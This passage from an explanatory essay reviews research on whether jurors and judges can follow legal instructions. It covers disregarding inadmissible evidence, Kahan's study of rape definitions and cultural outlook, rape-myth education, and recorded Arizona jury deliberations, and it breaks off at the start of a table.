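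People also have trouble disregarding information outside the courtroom. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994) in which students rated how nice a teaching assistant was, from 1 to 10. Students who had heard nothing bad about her gave an average of 9.33, while those who heard unflattering gossip from someone secretly working for the researchers gave 6.58. The average was hardly higher, at 6.71, when the gossiper added that she probably shouldn't have said those things, but it was 8.09 when she said she had been thinking of somebody else. Students discounted the gossip much more when they learned it was false than when they learned it was indiscreet, but even then they rated the assistant lower than students who had heard no gossip.

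In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants in a meta-analysis. They found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the expected direction, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. They described the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". It was larger when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence had been obtained illegally, and smaller when the judge said that the evidence was unreliable, was hearsay or had no bearing on the case. This fits the wiretap experiment well. The wiretap experiment is stronger evidence that the reason matters, because Kassin and Sommers changed only the reason, whereas the studies in which the judge gave a reason may also have differed in other ways.

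Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors give evidence extra weight when a lawyer objects to it and the judge admits it. The students who convicted 79 percent of the time were in a group where the judge had admitted the tape over an objection. Without the objection, they might have convicted less often, and the instruction about the warrant would then have removed less than 44 percent of the tape's effect.

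Telling jurors why they should disregard evidence does not always help. In an experiment by Pickel (1995), mock jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge explained why they should, but they disregarded a previous conviction only when the judge did not explain. Perhaps the explanation kept the conviction in their minds, or perhaps it did not convince them. Fleming, Wegener and Petty (1999) found that mock jurors did disregard illegally obtained evidence. A reason probably helps when it changes what jurors believe about the evidence. If the evidence still seems as good as before, disregarding it means accepting a less accurate verdict for the sake of some other goal, and people differ in how willing they are to do that.

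### Ironic suppression and reactance

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that trying not to think about something can bring it to mind. To check that they are succeeding, people have to remember what they are avoiding, which keeps the thought easy to recall. When they are tired or busy, their deliberate effort weakens but the checking continues, so the unwanted thought returns more strongly. Wegner called this an *ironic process*. A juror trying to follow days of testimony and a long set of instructions would probably be prone to it.

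In the best-known demonstration, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) told undergraduates not to think of a white bear. The students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. Afterwards, when they were free to think of anything, their earlier effort to suppress the thought made them think of the bear more often. The experiment measured thoughts rather than judgments, and a juror might keep thinking about the defendant's record but give it no weight in her verdict.

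The other main account is a motive that psychologists call *reactance*. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom often try to restore it by doing the forbidden thing. Jurors are told that the decision is theirs, and then the judge tells them which facts they may consider. Wolf and Montgomery (1977) tested this with a police officer's testimony about what he had seen on a stakeout. Mock jurors ignored the testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but used it when the judge also admonished them to disregard it.

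Sklansky (2013) points out in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* that the objection in that trial was odd. The defence argued that the stakeout "did not legally extend to" anything the officer saw concerning the defendant. Jurors may resent an order to disregard evidence more if the reason for it makes no sense to them.

Reactance is also hard to tell from ironic suppression in a result like this. A stern warning might annoy jurors, or it might make them try harder to suppress the testimony and so think about it more. A simpler possibility is that jurors took the warning as a sign that the testimony mattered. In a 1950s experiment at the University of Chicago, 30 mock juries heard a tape of a trial over a car crash. Juries awarded the injured woman an average of $33,000 when they learned that the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned that he was insured. When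 the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average was $46,000. The researcher, Dale Broeder, attributed the higher awards to the "fuss" made over the insurance.

The two accounts differ more clearly over remedies. Overloaded jurors need a simpler task, while jurors who feel pushed around need a milder order or a reason they accept. In the wiretap experiment, both groups heard about the same call and received the same order to disregard it, but only one group had trouble doing so. This suggests that difficulty in suppressing a thought is not the whole problem.

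A juror who willingly disregards evidence may still keep conclusions she drew from it. Wistrich and colleagues call this *mental contamination* and illustrate it with a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard. Students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were then told that they had scored well or badly, regardless of how they had done. The experimenters later admitted that all the notes were fake, but students who had been told they did well still expected to do well on a real version of the task. One had attributed her success to her love of Sylvia Plath's poetry, and she kept believing this after learning that the notes were fake. Similarly, a juror who hears about a confession may decide that the defendant's nervousness on the stand was a sign of guilt, and still think so after she has put the confession aside. Smith and Studebaker's students had also remembered a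 burglary as more typical than it was without noticing any distortion.

### Four remedies for a bias that did not appear

Sandberg and colleagues tried to find a set of additions that would make the standard instruction work. They took two from earlier jury research. In the *suspicion* version, the defence lawyer asked why the prosecution had brought up inadmissible evidence and suggested that its case must be weak. In the *substantive reason* version, the judge explained why the evidence was of little value. The other two came from research on persuasion and sales. In the *commitment* version, jurors committed at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence. In the *advice* version, they gave advice on how future jurors could do so.

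Their mock jurors were American adults eligible for jury service, recruited online. They read about a man who was charged with second-degree murder for shooting someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. All 322 people in the first study read about the conviction and received the judge's standard instruction to disregard it. Each of the four additions was either present or absent, giving 16 combinations with about 20 people in each. Every addition was present for about half of the sample, so the researchers could use all 322 people to estimate its effect.

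None of the four additions had a significant effect by itself. The estimated effect of the substantive reason, which had worked well in Kassin and Sommers's study, was slightly in the wrong direction, possibly because calling a conviction old discredits it much less than calling a tape inaudible. Only the four-way interaction was significant ($p = 0.03$). Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the additions work in combination. They estimated the chance of a not-guilty vote at 48 percent with none of the additions and 60 percent with all four.

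The study tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens this conclusion. If none of the additions had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result among 15 independent tests at the 5 percent level would be $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54 percent.

The other problem is that the significant four-way interaction cannot show that the full package beats the standard instruction. They coded each addition as $+1$ if it was present and $-1$ if it was absent, and the interaction is the product of the four numbers. That product is $+1$ for jurors who received an even number of additions (none, two or four) and $-1$ for those who received an odd number, so the interaction compares these two groups. Jurors who received the full package and jurors who received only the standard instruction are both in the even group. Jurors who received just commitment, advice and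 suspicion voted not guilty slightly more often (62 percent) than those who received the full package.

The second study tested the package more directly on 624 new people.

| Group | Number of people | Guilty votes |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read about the old conviction | 161 | 43.5% |
| Read about it, with no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| Read about it, with the standard instruction | 155 | 46.5% |
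| Read about it, with the standard instruction and the package | 156 | 37.2% |

An overall test found no significant differences among the four groups ($p = 0.371$). Comparing only the last two rows gives $p = 0.098$ on an ordinary two-tailed test, which counts large differences in either direction. Sandberg and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the figure to 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The choice is defensible because they predicted the direction beforehand, but a result that depends on it is weak. They also write that people given the standard instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is the odds ratio. The conviction rates were 46.5% and 37.2%, a ratio of 1.25.

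A more basic problem is that reading about the old conviction raised guilty votes by only 1.2 percentage points (first two rows), which is well within chance ($p = 0.823$). An instruction to disregard is supposed to return the rate of guilty votes to what it would have been without the evidence, but here the rate had barely moved. The formula gives $(44.7 - 46.5)/(44.7 - 43.5)$, or minus 150 percent of the effect removed, which is meaningless because the denominator is almost zero. Sandberg and colleagues nevertheless write that the evidence has demonstrated "yet again" that such instructions do not protect defendants, though they admit that the old conviction's lack of effect could explain the result. With groups of this size, the old conviction could have changed the rate by about 10 points in either direction without the study detecting it, so the experiment cannot show that the instruction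 works either.

The package may not have helped jurors disregard the old conviction. Those who received it convicted less often than people who had never read about the conviction, although that gap could also be chance. If the gap is real, these jurors did more than put the conviction aside. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* (Cope, 1988) reports that some jurors try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they end up leaning towards the defendant. The package also included a defence lawyer's argument that the prosecution's case was weak, which could persuade jurors to acquit in any trial. Testing a similar argument on jurors who had not read about the old conviction would show how much of the package's effect was ordinary persuasion.

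Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the second study, and the researchers' only check on attention was a minimum time on each page. One participant wrote that they had a reasonable doubt, but that the defendant was guilty because the victim was killed. That juror was not following the most basic instruction in the trial, so an instruction about an old conviction was unlikely to affect their verdict.

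Older experiments have the same ambiguity. Sue, Smith and Caldwell (1973) found that when the other evidence was weak, an incriminating recording influenced mock jurors even after the judge told them to disregard it. When the other evidence was strong, the recording made no difference, with or without the instruction. From the second result alone, a reviewer could conclude either that jurors had obeyed perfectly or that the instruction had done nothing. Reviewers have disagreed in this way about Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981). Wistrich and colleagues list it among the experiments in which instructions had no effect, while Sklansky reports that its jurors followed the instruction to disregard the prosecution's evidence. Both could be right if that evidence had little influence to begin with.

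### Sklansky's defence of the instructions

Sklansky, a law professor, thinks that lawyers and psychologists have been far too pessimistic about these instructions. He agrees that nobody can forget evidence on command, but disregarding it only means not relying on it. People do this whenever they apply a legal rule, since a rule makes only some facts count. The white bear experiment tested whether people could keep a thought out of their heads, so it has limited bearing on the jurors' task.

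Sklansky also distinguishes between instructions working perfectly and working at all. When the judge in the wiretap experiment excluded the tape for lack of a warrant, its effect fell by 24 percentage points, which supports his view, though a critic can point to the 31 points that remained. He thinks that a modest leftover bias may not add much to the many errors trials already contain.

Many psychologists believe that jurors fit the evidence into a story, which then affects how they interpret each new piece. If so, it might seem impossible for them to disregard one piece after it has shaped their understanding of the others. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new witnesses contradict earlier ones, so they must have some ability to disregard evidence. This is a fair answer to the claim that they can't, but it doesn't show that they disregard it completely.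 The example of the students who kept their confidence after learning that the suicide notes were fake suggests that they often don't.

His main argument draws on the 33 published studies of mock jurors he found. Instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired, and hardly any specific result has been replicated. Later writers have also misreported some of the results in which instructions worked. In 1973, researchers at the London School of Economics found that an instruction completely removed the effect of a similar previous conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Others have since described the study as finding that the instruction worked in only one case, only slightly, or not at all.

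Sklansky thinks the experiments are often designed in ways that make instructions look ineffective. Some researchers compared jurors who had received an instruction with only one other group, jurors who had never heard the evidence. That comparison can show whether an instruction works perfectly, but showing whether it helped would also require a group that was free to use the evidence. Other researchers wrote instructions that would not have prevented the bias even if jurors had followed them exactly. In the bank robbery case used by Greene and Dodge (1995), the judge told jurors to use the outcome of an earlier trial only to help identify the robber. A juror who reasoned that the defendant had robbed before and so had probably robbed this bank would have been following that instruction.

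Most mock jurors also decided alone, whereas real jurors have to give reasons to eleven other people who heard the same instruction. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed wholly effective for mock jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who did not. Steblay and colleagues also found signs that deliberation helps, but from only four tests. However, Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Hans and Doob in which deliberation increased the effect of inadmissible evidence, which contradicts Sklansky's claim that no evidence points the other way.

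Sklansky also suspects publication bias. He argues that psychologists expected the instructions to fail and enjoyed proving judges wrong, so they may have been quicker to publish studies in which the instructions failed. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much it has distorted the results.

Sklansky reads Steblay and colleagues' meta-analysis as good news, because the evidence had only a small effect once the judge had told jurors to disregard it. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), a law paper, cites the same meta-analysis as evidence that general limiting instructions are inadequate. A small remaining effect is compatible with both readings, because an instruction can help without being enough. But Sklansky's reading also requires that the evidence had a clearly larger effect without the instruction. Otherwise, the effect may have been small because the evidence was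 weak, like the old conviction in Sandberg and colleagues' study. The wiretap experiment supports his view better because it included a group that was free to use the tape.

It is therefore reasonable to think that instructions to disregard evidence have some effect, especially when the judge can truthfully say that the evidence is unreliable. The case is much weaker when the evidence is reliable but forbidden. Even a small remaining influence from such evidence could decide a close case, and the defendant would have no way of knowing that it had.

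### Whether judges do better

Judges who try cases without a jury often have to ignore evidence they have excluded. They might be better at this than jurors, since they have legal training, know why the rules exist and do it regularly. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences in the United States. The judges ruled on short written cases, and for each case the researchers compared judges who had seen inadmissible information with those who had not.

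In one case, a delivery company's truck had hit a 31-year-old teacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, and the judge had to set damages for pain and suffering. Before the trial, the same judge had led settlement talks, which failed. Only some judges learned that the teacher's lawyer had demanded a particular sum during the talks. All of them read a reminder that settlement talks are not admissible evidence.

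| Demand in the settlement talks | Average award with the demand | Average award without it | Median with the demand | Median without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $175,000 | $612,000 | $1,396,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $10 million | $2,210,000 | $808,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. People estimating an uncertain number start from any figure they have heard and adjust too little. The medians moved less than the averages, so the typical judge was less affected than the averages suggest, but awards shifted across the whole range.

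In another case, judges had to decide whether a film studio had promised a consultant a producer credit. Some also had to listen to a tape of the consultant talking to his lawyer and rule on whether it was privileged. On the tape he admitted that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the 45 judges who knew nothing of the tape, 56 percent found for him, compared with 29 percent of the 24 who heard it and ruled it privileged. Those 24 were not a random group, since they had chosen how to rule, but the figure for all 36 judges who heard the tape was almost the same, at 28 percent.

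An alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing also influenced the judges. But knowing what a search had found made no detectable difference when judges decided whether the police had had good enough grounds for it. Judges also seemed able to ignore a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. A blog post about the research, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), reports that 17.7 percent of judges who didn't know of the confession convicted, compared with 20.7 percent of those who did.

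Wistrich and colleagues note that the judges managed to disregard evidence in cases that directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may take those rules more seriously than the students took the missing warrant, which would fit the idea that people follow rulings whose reasons they accept. Yet judges also understand why talks with a lawyer are kept private, and they still could not ignore the tape. A judge may accept the reason for a rule and want to disregard the evidence, but be unable to. Their success in disregarding the confession is also less certain than it looks, because the comparison did not include judges who were free to use it. A confession would normally be powerful evidence, but how much it would have added in this case is unknown.

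The researchers did not give the same cases to jurors, so they could not say whether judges did better. Landsman and Rakos (1994) had made that comparison for one kind of evidence, safety improvements a defendant made after an accident. The evidence influenced judges and adults eligible for jury service to a similar degree.

Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who has led settlement talks should not decide the same case. They also favour jury trials over trials by a judge alone, because a judge can often keep inadmissible evidence from a jury but usually has to see it herself to exclude it.

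## Jurors given different legal definitions of rape

In *Culture, Cognition, and Consent*, Kahan (2010) gave 1,500 American adults the same account of an alleged rape but varied the legal definition they had to apply, to test whether their verdicts would change with it. The experiments on excluded evidence had instead kept the law the same and varied what jurors heard.

The account came from *Commonwealth v. Berkowitz*, a Pennsylvania case. A male student had intercourse with a female acquaintance in his dormitory room. Both testified that she said "no" repeatedly, before and during intercourse. She did not resist physically, and he did not threaten her verbally. He claimed he took her words as encouragement. A jury convicted him of rape, but in 1994 the state's supreme court ruled that the evidence could not establish "forcible compulsion", which Pennsylvania law required. It upheld only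 his conviction for indecent assault, a lesser offence. Kahan kept the facts almost unchanged and called the students Dave and Lucy.

### Four definitions and the verdicts they called for

Kahan randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 300. One group read no definition. The *common-law* group read that a man is guilty of rape if he uses force or the threat of force to have intercourse with a woman without her consent, and knows or reasonably should know that she does not consent. The other three definitions each removed some of these conditions. Participants then rated the statement "Dave should be found guilty of rape" on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The last column counts everyone who agreed, even slightly.

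| Group | Force or threat required? | When is there no consent? | Does a mistake about consent excuse him? | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | | | | 53% |
| Common law | Yes | Not defined | Yes, if reasonable | 53% |
| Strict liability | Yes | Not defined | No | 55% |
| Reform | No | No "words or overt actions indicating a freely given agreement" | No | 62% |
| No means no | No | She communicates by actions or words, including the word "no", that she does not consent | Not if he knows she said "no" | 65% |

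Not every definition should have changed the verdict. Under strict liability, a juror who saw no force should still acquit. Removing the excuse of mistake matters only to jurors who thought that Dave used force and that Lucy did not consent, but that he had reasonably misunderstood her. There were probably few such jurors, so a rise of two points may be about what would happen if jurors applied the law correctly.

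The reform definition should have mattered more, because jurors no longer had to find force. They only had to decide whether Lucy had shown agreement by words or overt actions. She said "no", but Dave testified that she returned his kisses and helped him undress her, so a juror who believed him could still acquit. Dave admitted that she had said "no", and Kahan concludes that jurors given the "no means no" definition therefore had seemingly no basis for disputing his guilt. Yet 35 percent of them did not agree that he was guilty.

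The supreme court's ruling suggests that the common-law group should have acquitted. If so, perfect adherence would have produced 0 percent guilty votes in that group and 100 percent in the "no means no" group. The actual figures were 53 and 65 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points instead of 100. This measure is harsh because Kahan did not tell participants how courts define force, so someone could reasonably have decided that Dave used force when he lay on top of Lucy.

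Kahan reports that the strict-liability and reform definitions had no effect. That seems right for strict liability, but the reform group's conviction rate was nine percentage points higher than the common-law group's. In a direct comparison of the two percentages, a gap that size between groups of 300 would be narrowly statistically significant. It was not significant in Kahan's statistical model, which uses all six degrees of agreement and adjusts for participants' backgrounds. The reform definition may have had a small effect that the experiment could not measure reliably.

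### The definition compared with cultural outlook

Kahan also measured participants' cultural outlook by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "Society as a whole has become too soft and feminine". He calls people *hierarchical* if they favour a society with distinct ranks and roles, including traditional roles for men and women, and *egalitarian* if they reject such distinctions. The table shows his model's estimates of how much each difference changed a participant's chance of agreeing with two statements. The figures are percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error.

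| Comparison | "Dave should be found guilty of rape" | Lucy "really did consent" |
|---|---|---|
| "No means no" instead of the common law | +10.6 (±6.9) | −10.1 (±6.8) |
| Egalitarian instead of hierarchical | +22.8 (±7.6) | −27.7 (±7.8) |

Outlook therefore appears to matter more than twice as much as the most effective definition, but the ratio depends on which people Kahan chose to compare. His "hierarchical" and "egalitarian" participants are one standard deviation either side of the average, so they are two apart. People one standard deviation apart would differ by about 11 points on guilt, roughly the effect of the most effective definition. Kahan also assigned the definitions at random, whereas people with different outlooks already differed in other ways that he could only partly adjust for. His figures are therefore better evidence that the definition had a modest effect than that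 outlook caused a larger one.

Men and women convicted at the same rate, 58 percent. Among hierarchical participants, though, women were 6.8 points less likely than men to convict, with a margin of error of 6.4. Kahan had predicted this difference. He argued that women who have earned respect by following traditional sexual norms have the most to lose if others can break those norms and escape blame by saying "no" when they mean "yes", so they are the quickest to suspect a woman of doing so. The prediction was unusual, so its success counts in the theory's favour, but the difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

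### How people can accept a rule and disagree about the facts

To decide whether Lucy consented and what Dave believed, jurors had to draw inferences from her words, his behaviour and what they thought such behaviour usually means. Kahan argues that people make these inferences in line with their group's values, a tendency he calls *cultural cognition*. People with similar lives learn to read behaviour in similar ways. They also have a motive to avoid beliefs that conflict with their values, since such beliefs are uncomfortable and may lead people they depend on to respect them less.

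Two jurors can therefore agree that intercourse without consent is rape and still reach opposite verdicts, because only one of them thinks Lucy consented. Both would sincerely say they had followed the law. By contrast, a juror who judges a case by its resemblance to a prototype has the wrong idea of the crime itself. Forgetting is also a less likely explanation here than in Smith's experiments, because Kahan's participants could look back at the testimony and legal rules while they answered.

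Their answers show how the facts could remain in dispute. Across all groups, 72 percent agreed that Lucy had made her lack of consent clear by saying "no" several times. But 66 percent also agreed that she would have tried to push Dave off if she had really meant it. At least 38 percent must have agreed with both statements. Only 46 percent thought it would have been reasonable for Dave to believe she consented, but 63 percent thought he did believe it.

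These answers suggest why clearer wording would not be enough. A legislature can delete the requirement of force, as the reform definition did, but jurors who think an unwilling woman would struggle will still treat the absence of a struggle as evidence of consent when they decide on a verdict. A plainer explanation of "consent" will not help a juror who already understands the word and believes that Lucy consented.

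Judges may do something similar. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, courts typically respond to a broader definition of rape by reinterpreting the remaining elements. After *Berkowitz*, for instance, Pennsylvania created an offence of sexual assault that required no force. A state appeals court later approved of telling juries to acquit a man who had made a reasonable mistake about consent.

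Drafters can instead replace the disputed fact with one that nobody disputes. "No means no" came close to this, because participants had to decide whether Lucy said "no", a feature question with an agreed answer, rather than whether she consented. It was also the only definition that clearly changed verdicts. Cultural cognition has a harder time explaining the 35 percent who still would not convict, since they could hardly have thought that Lucy never said "no". Kahan did not ask them for their reasons. Some may have read "communicates" to mean that the refusal had to be sincere, and better drafting might have persuaded them. Others may have rejected the rule, or taken "should be found guilty" as a request for their moral opinion.

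Kahan's own prediction that people would adjust their view of the facts to cancel out a change in the law also failed. He expected the "no means no" definition to make participants who wanted to acquit more inclined to see the facts in Dave's favour, but the group given that definition was less likely than the common-law group to say that Lucy had consented. The definition had about the same effect on hierarchical and egalitarian participants. The other two definitions made no significant difference to how people saw the facts. In the "no means no" group, 34 percent thought it would be unfair to convict Dave of so serious a crime, compared with 49 percent of the common-law group. This strict rule seems to have brought some people's own standards closer to the law, rather than provoking the resistance that some legal scholars had warned about.

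It is also unclear whether participants' values shaped what they saw as the facts, which then determined their verdicts, or whether participants reached a verdict first and answered the factual questions to match. Their answers to 11 statements about force, consent, belief and related matters were correlated closely enough for Kahan to combine them into a single scale. The law treats force, consent and belief as separate questions, but many participants may have had one overall impression of who was in the right. Under either explanation, their values could influence the verdict without their noticing.

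Like most mock jurors, Kahan's participants decided alone, and the rules they read did not mention reasonable doubt.

### Carpenter's challenge

Kahan's outlook scale covers opinions about race, wealth and crime as well as the roles of men and women. Carpenter (2017), in *Patriarchy, Not Hierarchy*, argues that the scale does not measure a single attitude. Up to seven of its 13 statements concern gender, and one covers inequalities of wealth, race and sex together, so a person who objects to only one of these inequalities has no clear way to answer. Kahan relied on the high correlation among the statements, but statements reflecting two distinct attitudes can also correlate highly if the same people tend to hold both.

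Carpenter reanalysed Kahan's data with separate measures of attitudes to gender and race. Participants whose views on gender were one standard deviation more traditional rated Dave's guilt a third of a standard deviation lower. Racial attitudes had no significant effect once he accounted for gender attitudes. He concludes that "patriarchy", meaning beliefs about the proper place of women, explains the verdicts better than a general liking for hierarchy.

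This is plausible, and it fits earlier research linking traditional views of gender to judgments about rape. The statistical separation is less secure. The two measures correlated at 0.87, so few participants were traditional about one subject and not the other. Carpenter also dropped four of the 13 statements and made other adjustments to get his model to fit, so the result is more likely to depend on chance features of this sample.

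The finding about definitions doesn't depend on which attitude matters, because Kahan assigned the definitions at random. They moved verdicts only a little. Carpenter checked for an effect of the definitions in the 717 participants he used for his final model, about half the sample, and found no significant differences among the five groups ($p = 0.81$). A sample that small could easily miss a ten-point effect, but there was so little sign of one that the effect of "no means no" looks less certain than Kahan's full results suggest.

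The choice between the two accounts matters more for remedies. Carpenter worries that if a general liking for hierarchy is the cause, police forces, universities and the military might be unfit to handle rape complaints, because they attract people who like hierarchy. If the cause is narrower beliefs about how women should behave, he argues, training aimed at those beliefs may be enough. His analysis does not test such training.

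### Correcting beliefs about how victims behave

Other researchers have given mock jurors information intended to correct *rape myths*, common but false beliefs such as that a genuine victim always fights back or goes straight to the police. Hudspith, Wager and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, searched 12 databases for experiments that compared mock jurors who received such information with others who did not. They found eight articles reporting 11 studies with a total of 2,542 participants, and the results were mixed.

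In one study, 233 people watched live reconstructions of a trial. Some heard a judge or an expert explain why a victim might delay reporting a rape or appear calm in court. In their deliberations, they gave the delay and the calmness less weight than people who had heard no explanation. But an explanation that victims may freeze instead of fighting back had no such effect. The researchers thought that jurors had understood it but believed it applied only to attacks by strangers, while the trial involved an acquaintance. As in Kahan's experiment, people could accept a general statement without seeing that it applied to the case they were judging.

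Making the connection explicit may help. In another study, students listened to a recorded trial in which an expert corrected several myths. Those who also heard the expert discuss a hypothetical example were more likely to convict than those who heard only the general facts. In a third study, an expert's testimony that freezing is common lowered the blame mock jurors placed on the defendant. Blame rose when the complainant also explained why she had frozen, but neither kind of evidence changed judgments of guilt.

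Instructions can also remove one bias and introduce another. In the largest study (1,085 participants), people who received no instruction found a visibly distressed complainant more credible than an unemotional one. The judge told a second group why a victim might not show emotion, and told a third only to think carefully about the evidence. Neither group made this distinction, but both found complainants less credible overall than the uninstructed group did. The researchers suggested that judges tell jurors how to assess credibility as well as which signs to distrust.

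This may be why these corrections worked less well than Smith's corrections about kidnapping. In Smith's study, the judge told jurors that the law did not require a ransom, which settled that question for them. A judge who says that a late report does not prove a woman is lying still leaves jurors to decide whether the woman in their case is telling the truth.

Who provides the information may also matter. The information had no effect when it came from a prosecution lawyer, whom jurors may regard as partisan. In one study, an expert's testimony made juries more likely to convict, but cross-examination of the expert reversed this effect.

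Hudspith and colleagues caution that many of the studies were weak. Most used students, few explained how they assigned people to groups, and only two reported calculating beforehand how many participants they needed. Most of the trials also had no agreed correct verdict, so a higher conviction rate shows that the information influenced jurors, but not that it made them more accurate.

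## What real juries do with their instructions

Nobody's freedom or money depended on what Kahan's participants decided. Real jurors have to argue the case with one another and live with the verdict. They might therefore apply the law more carefully than research participants, but they also have more reason to care whether the result seems fair. Courts almost never let outsiders watch juries deliberate, so most researchers have had to interview jurors afterwards.

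*Real Jurors' Understanding of the Law in Real Cases* (Ellsworth, Reifman and Gusick, 1992) surveyed 224 Michigan citizens called for jury duty over two months. Some had served on juries. The rest had reported for duty but never sat on a case, so their answers showed what similar people knew without a judge's instructions. The jurors who had served understood fewer than half of the instructions they received. They did significantly better than those who had not served on procedural law, which governs how trials and juries work, but no better on the criminal law itself. Legal definitions had also done little to help students recognise unusual crimes in Smith's experiments. *Do Jurors Understand Criminal Jury Instructions?* (Kramer and Koenig, 1990) tested 600 Michigan jurors on the instructions from their own trials and found mixed understanding.

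A questionnaire tests what each juror can remember alone, but a jury may need only one member who remembers the rule or has it on paper. Verdicts also look better than these scores suggest, because judges who are asked how they would have decided the same trials usually agree with the jury. Kalven and Zeisel found 78 percent agreement in 3,576 criminal trials in the 1960s, and later studies mostly found about 75 percent. But jurors who ignored the law could still reach the judge's verdict if their values matched the law or if the evidence clearly favored one side.

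### Fifty recorded deliberations

Arizona's supreme court let researchers film civil juries because it wanted to know whether jurors should be allowed to discuss a case during breaks in the trial. *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) used the recordings to study how 50 of these juries handled the law. About half the cases involved traffic accidents, and most of the rest involved other injuries. Every juror had a copy of the judge's instructions, which averaged 17 pages.

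The researchers transcribed 78,864 comments and classified 13,519 of them, or 17 percent, as about the law. They counted conservatively, excluding comments such as "I don't think it was his fault" that someone who had never heard the judge could have made. They then checked each legal comment against the instructions.

| Comments about the law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10,702 | 79.2% |
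| Misunderstood the law | 2,169 | 16.0% |
| Resisted the law | 438 | 3.2% |
| Unclear | 210 | 1.6% |

These jurors did not ignore their instructions. Thirty-eight of the 50 juries began discussing the substance of the law within ten minutes, and in 46 someone read an instruction aloud. The juries discussed three quarters of the legal topics relevant to their case. They still made many errors, about 52 per jury on average, but the number varied widely. Half of the juries made 30 or fewer, and six made more than 100.

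Many errors were trivial, such as thinking that every juror had to sign the verdict form. Others could have changed the result. One jury asked whether it had to find for the plaintiff because the defendant had admitted negligence. It did not, because a negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused the injury. The question is in ordinary English, and the difficulty lies in how the rules fit together. Diamond and colleagues found that such problems, and gaps in the instructions, caused more trouble than legal jargon. They judged that errors left most verdicts unaffected but had some influence on the damages in several cases.

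The sample may make juries look better than they are. All the lawyers and parties had to consent to filming, which left only 22 percent of otherwise eligible trials, and a car accident is easier to understand than a complex fraud. Jurors can also state the law correctly and then vote against it, and those who say nothing may have misunderstood it. Even so, 79 percent is much higher than the 51 percent Ellsworth found in 1989 when she checked mock jurors' references to their instructions.

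### What discussion corrects and what it spreads

In the recordings, jurors held one another to the rules. In one case, a juror wondered whether an injured man had been paid for the hours of work he missed. Another interrupted to say that this was speculation, which the judge had forbidden, and a third agreed that they should not speculate, "even though we would like to". On 62 percent of the juries, at least one juror warned another not to speculate.

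Experiments have shown less benefit from discussion. Diamond and colleagues cite two studies of mock jurors in death penalty cases. In one, by Lynch and Haney, jurors still answered fewer than half of the questions about their instructions correctly after deliberating. In the other, by Wiener and colleagues, deliberation made essentially no difference. Jurors can correct an error through discussion only if one of them knows the right answer and speaks up.

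Discussion can also spread mistakes about the evidence. Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, had 339 Australian adults read a transcript of a sexual assault trial and give a verdict. The participants then read an invented deliberation in which jurors misstated four facts, either all in the prosecution's favour or all in the defence's. In the transcript, the complainant went to the police after a month, but the jurors said one day or two months. Beforehand, about two thirds of each group voted guilty. Afterwards, 75 percent did so if the errors had favoured the prosecution, and 49 percent if they had favoured the defence.

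Half of the participants received a warning from the judge that other jurors might misremember the facts and distort their own memory of the trial. The warning had no detectable effect on verdicts or memory. When these 170 people later summarised the judge's instructions, only 11 (6.5 percent) mentioned it unprompted. When asked directly, 75 percent said the judge had given the warning, but so did 36 percent of the people who had never received it. The test was a little unfair because the warning asked jurors to correct errors during their deliberations, and participants who only read a transcript had no chance to do that.

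### What plain language gains

Some instructions are so badly written that jurors can hardly be blamed for misreading them. Illinois juries deciding whether to impose the death penalty once had to interpret a sentence that contained four negatives and the word "preclude", which many students in an informal test took to be the opposite of "conclude". Committees of lawyers write most standard instructions, and their first concern is to avoid legal errors that an appeal court might find. California rewrote its instructions in plainer English in 2003 with linguists on the team, and *How to Talk So Juries Will Listen* (2021) describes how California's example inspired Massachusetts.

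Severance and Loftus, in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*, chose which jury instructions to rewrite by looking at questions real juries had sent to judges. In 405 trials in Washington State, about a quarter of juries had sent at least one. Many asked about reasonable doubt or criminal intent. The researchers rewrote the instructions on both, as well as those on jurors' general duties and the use of a defendant's previous convictions. They shortened sentences, replaced rare words and made passive verbs active. The old instruction on convictions allowed jurors to use them to judge credibility "and for no other purpose", while the new one explicitly barred jurors from using them to decide guilt.

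Students watched a filmed burglary trial, heard one version of the jury instructions or the other, and took a multiple-choice test. Severance, Greene and Loftus then repeated the test with 306 people who had served as jurors or were waiting at the courthouse to serve (*Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, 1984). The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group and questions | Old wording | New wording |
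|---|---|---|
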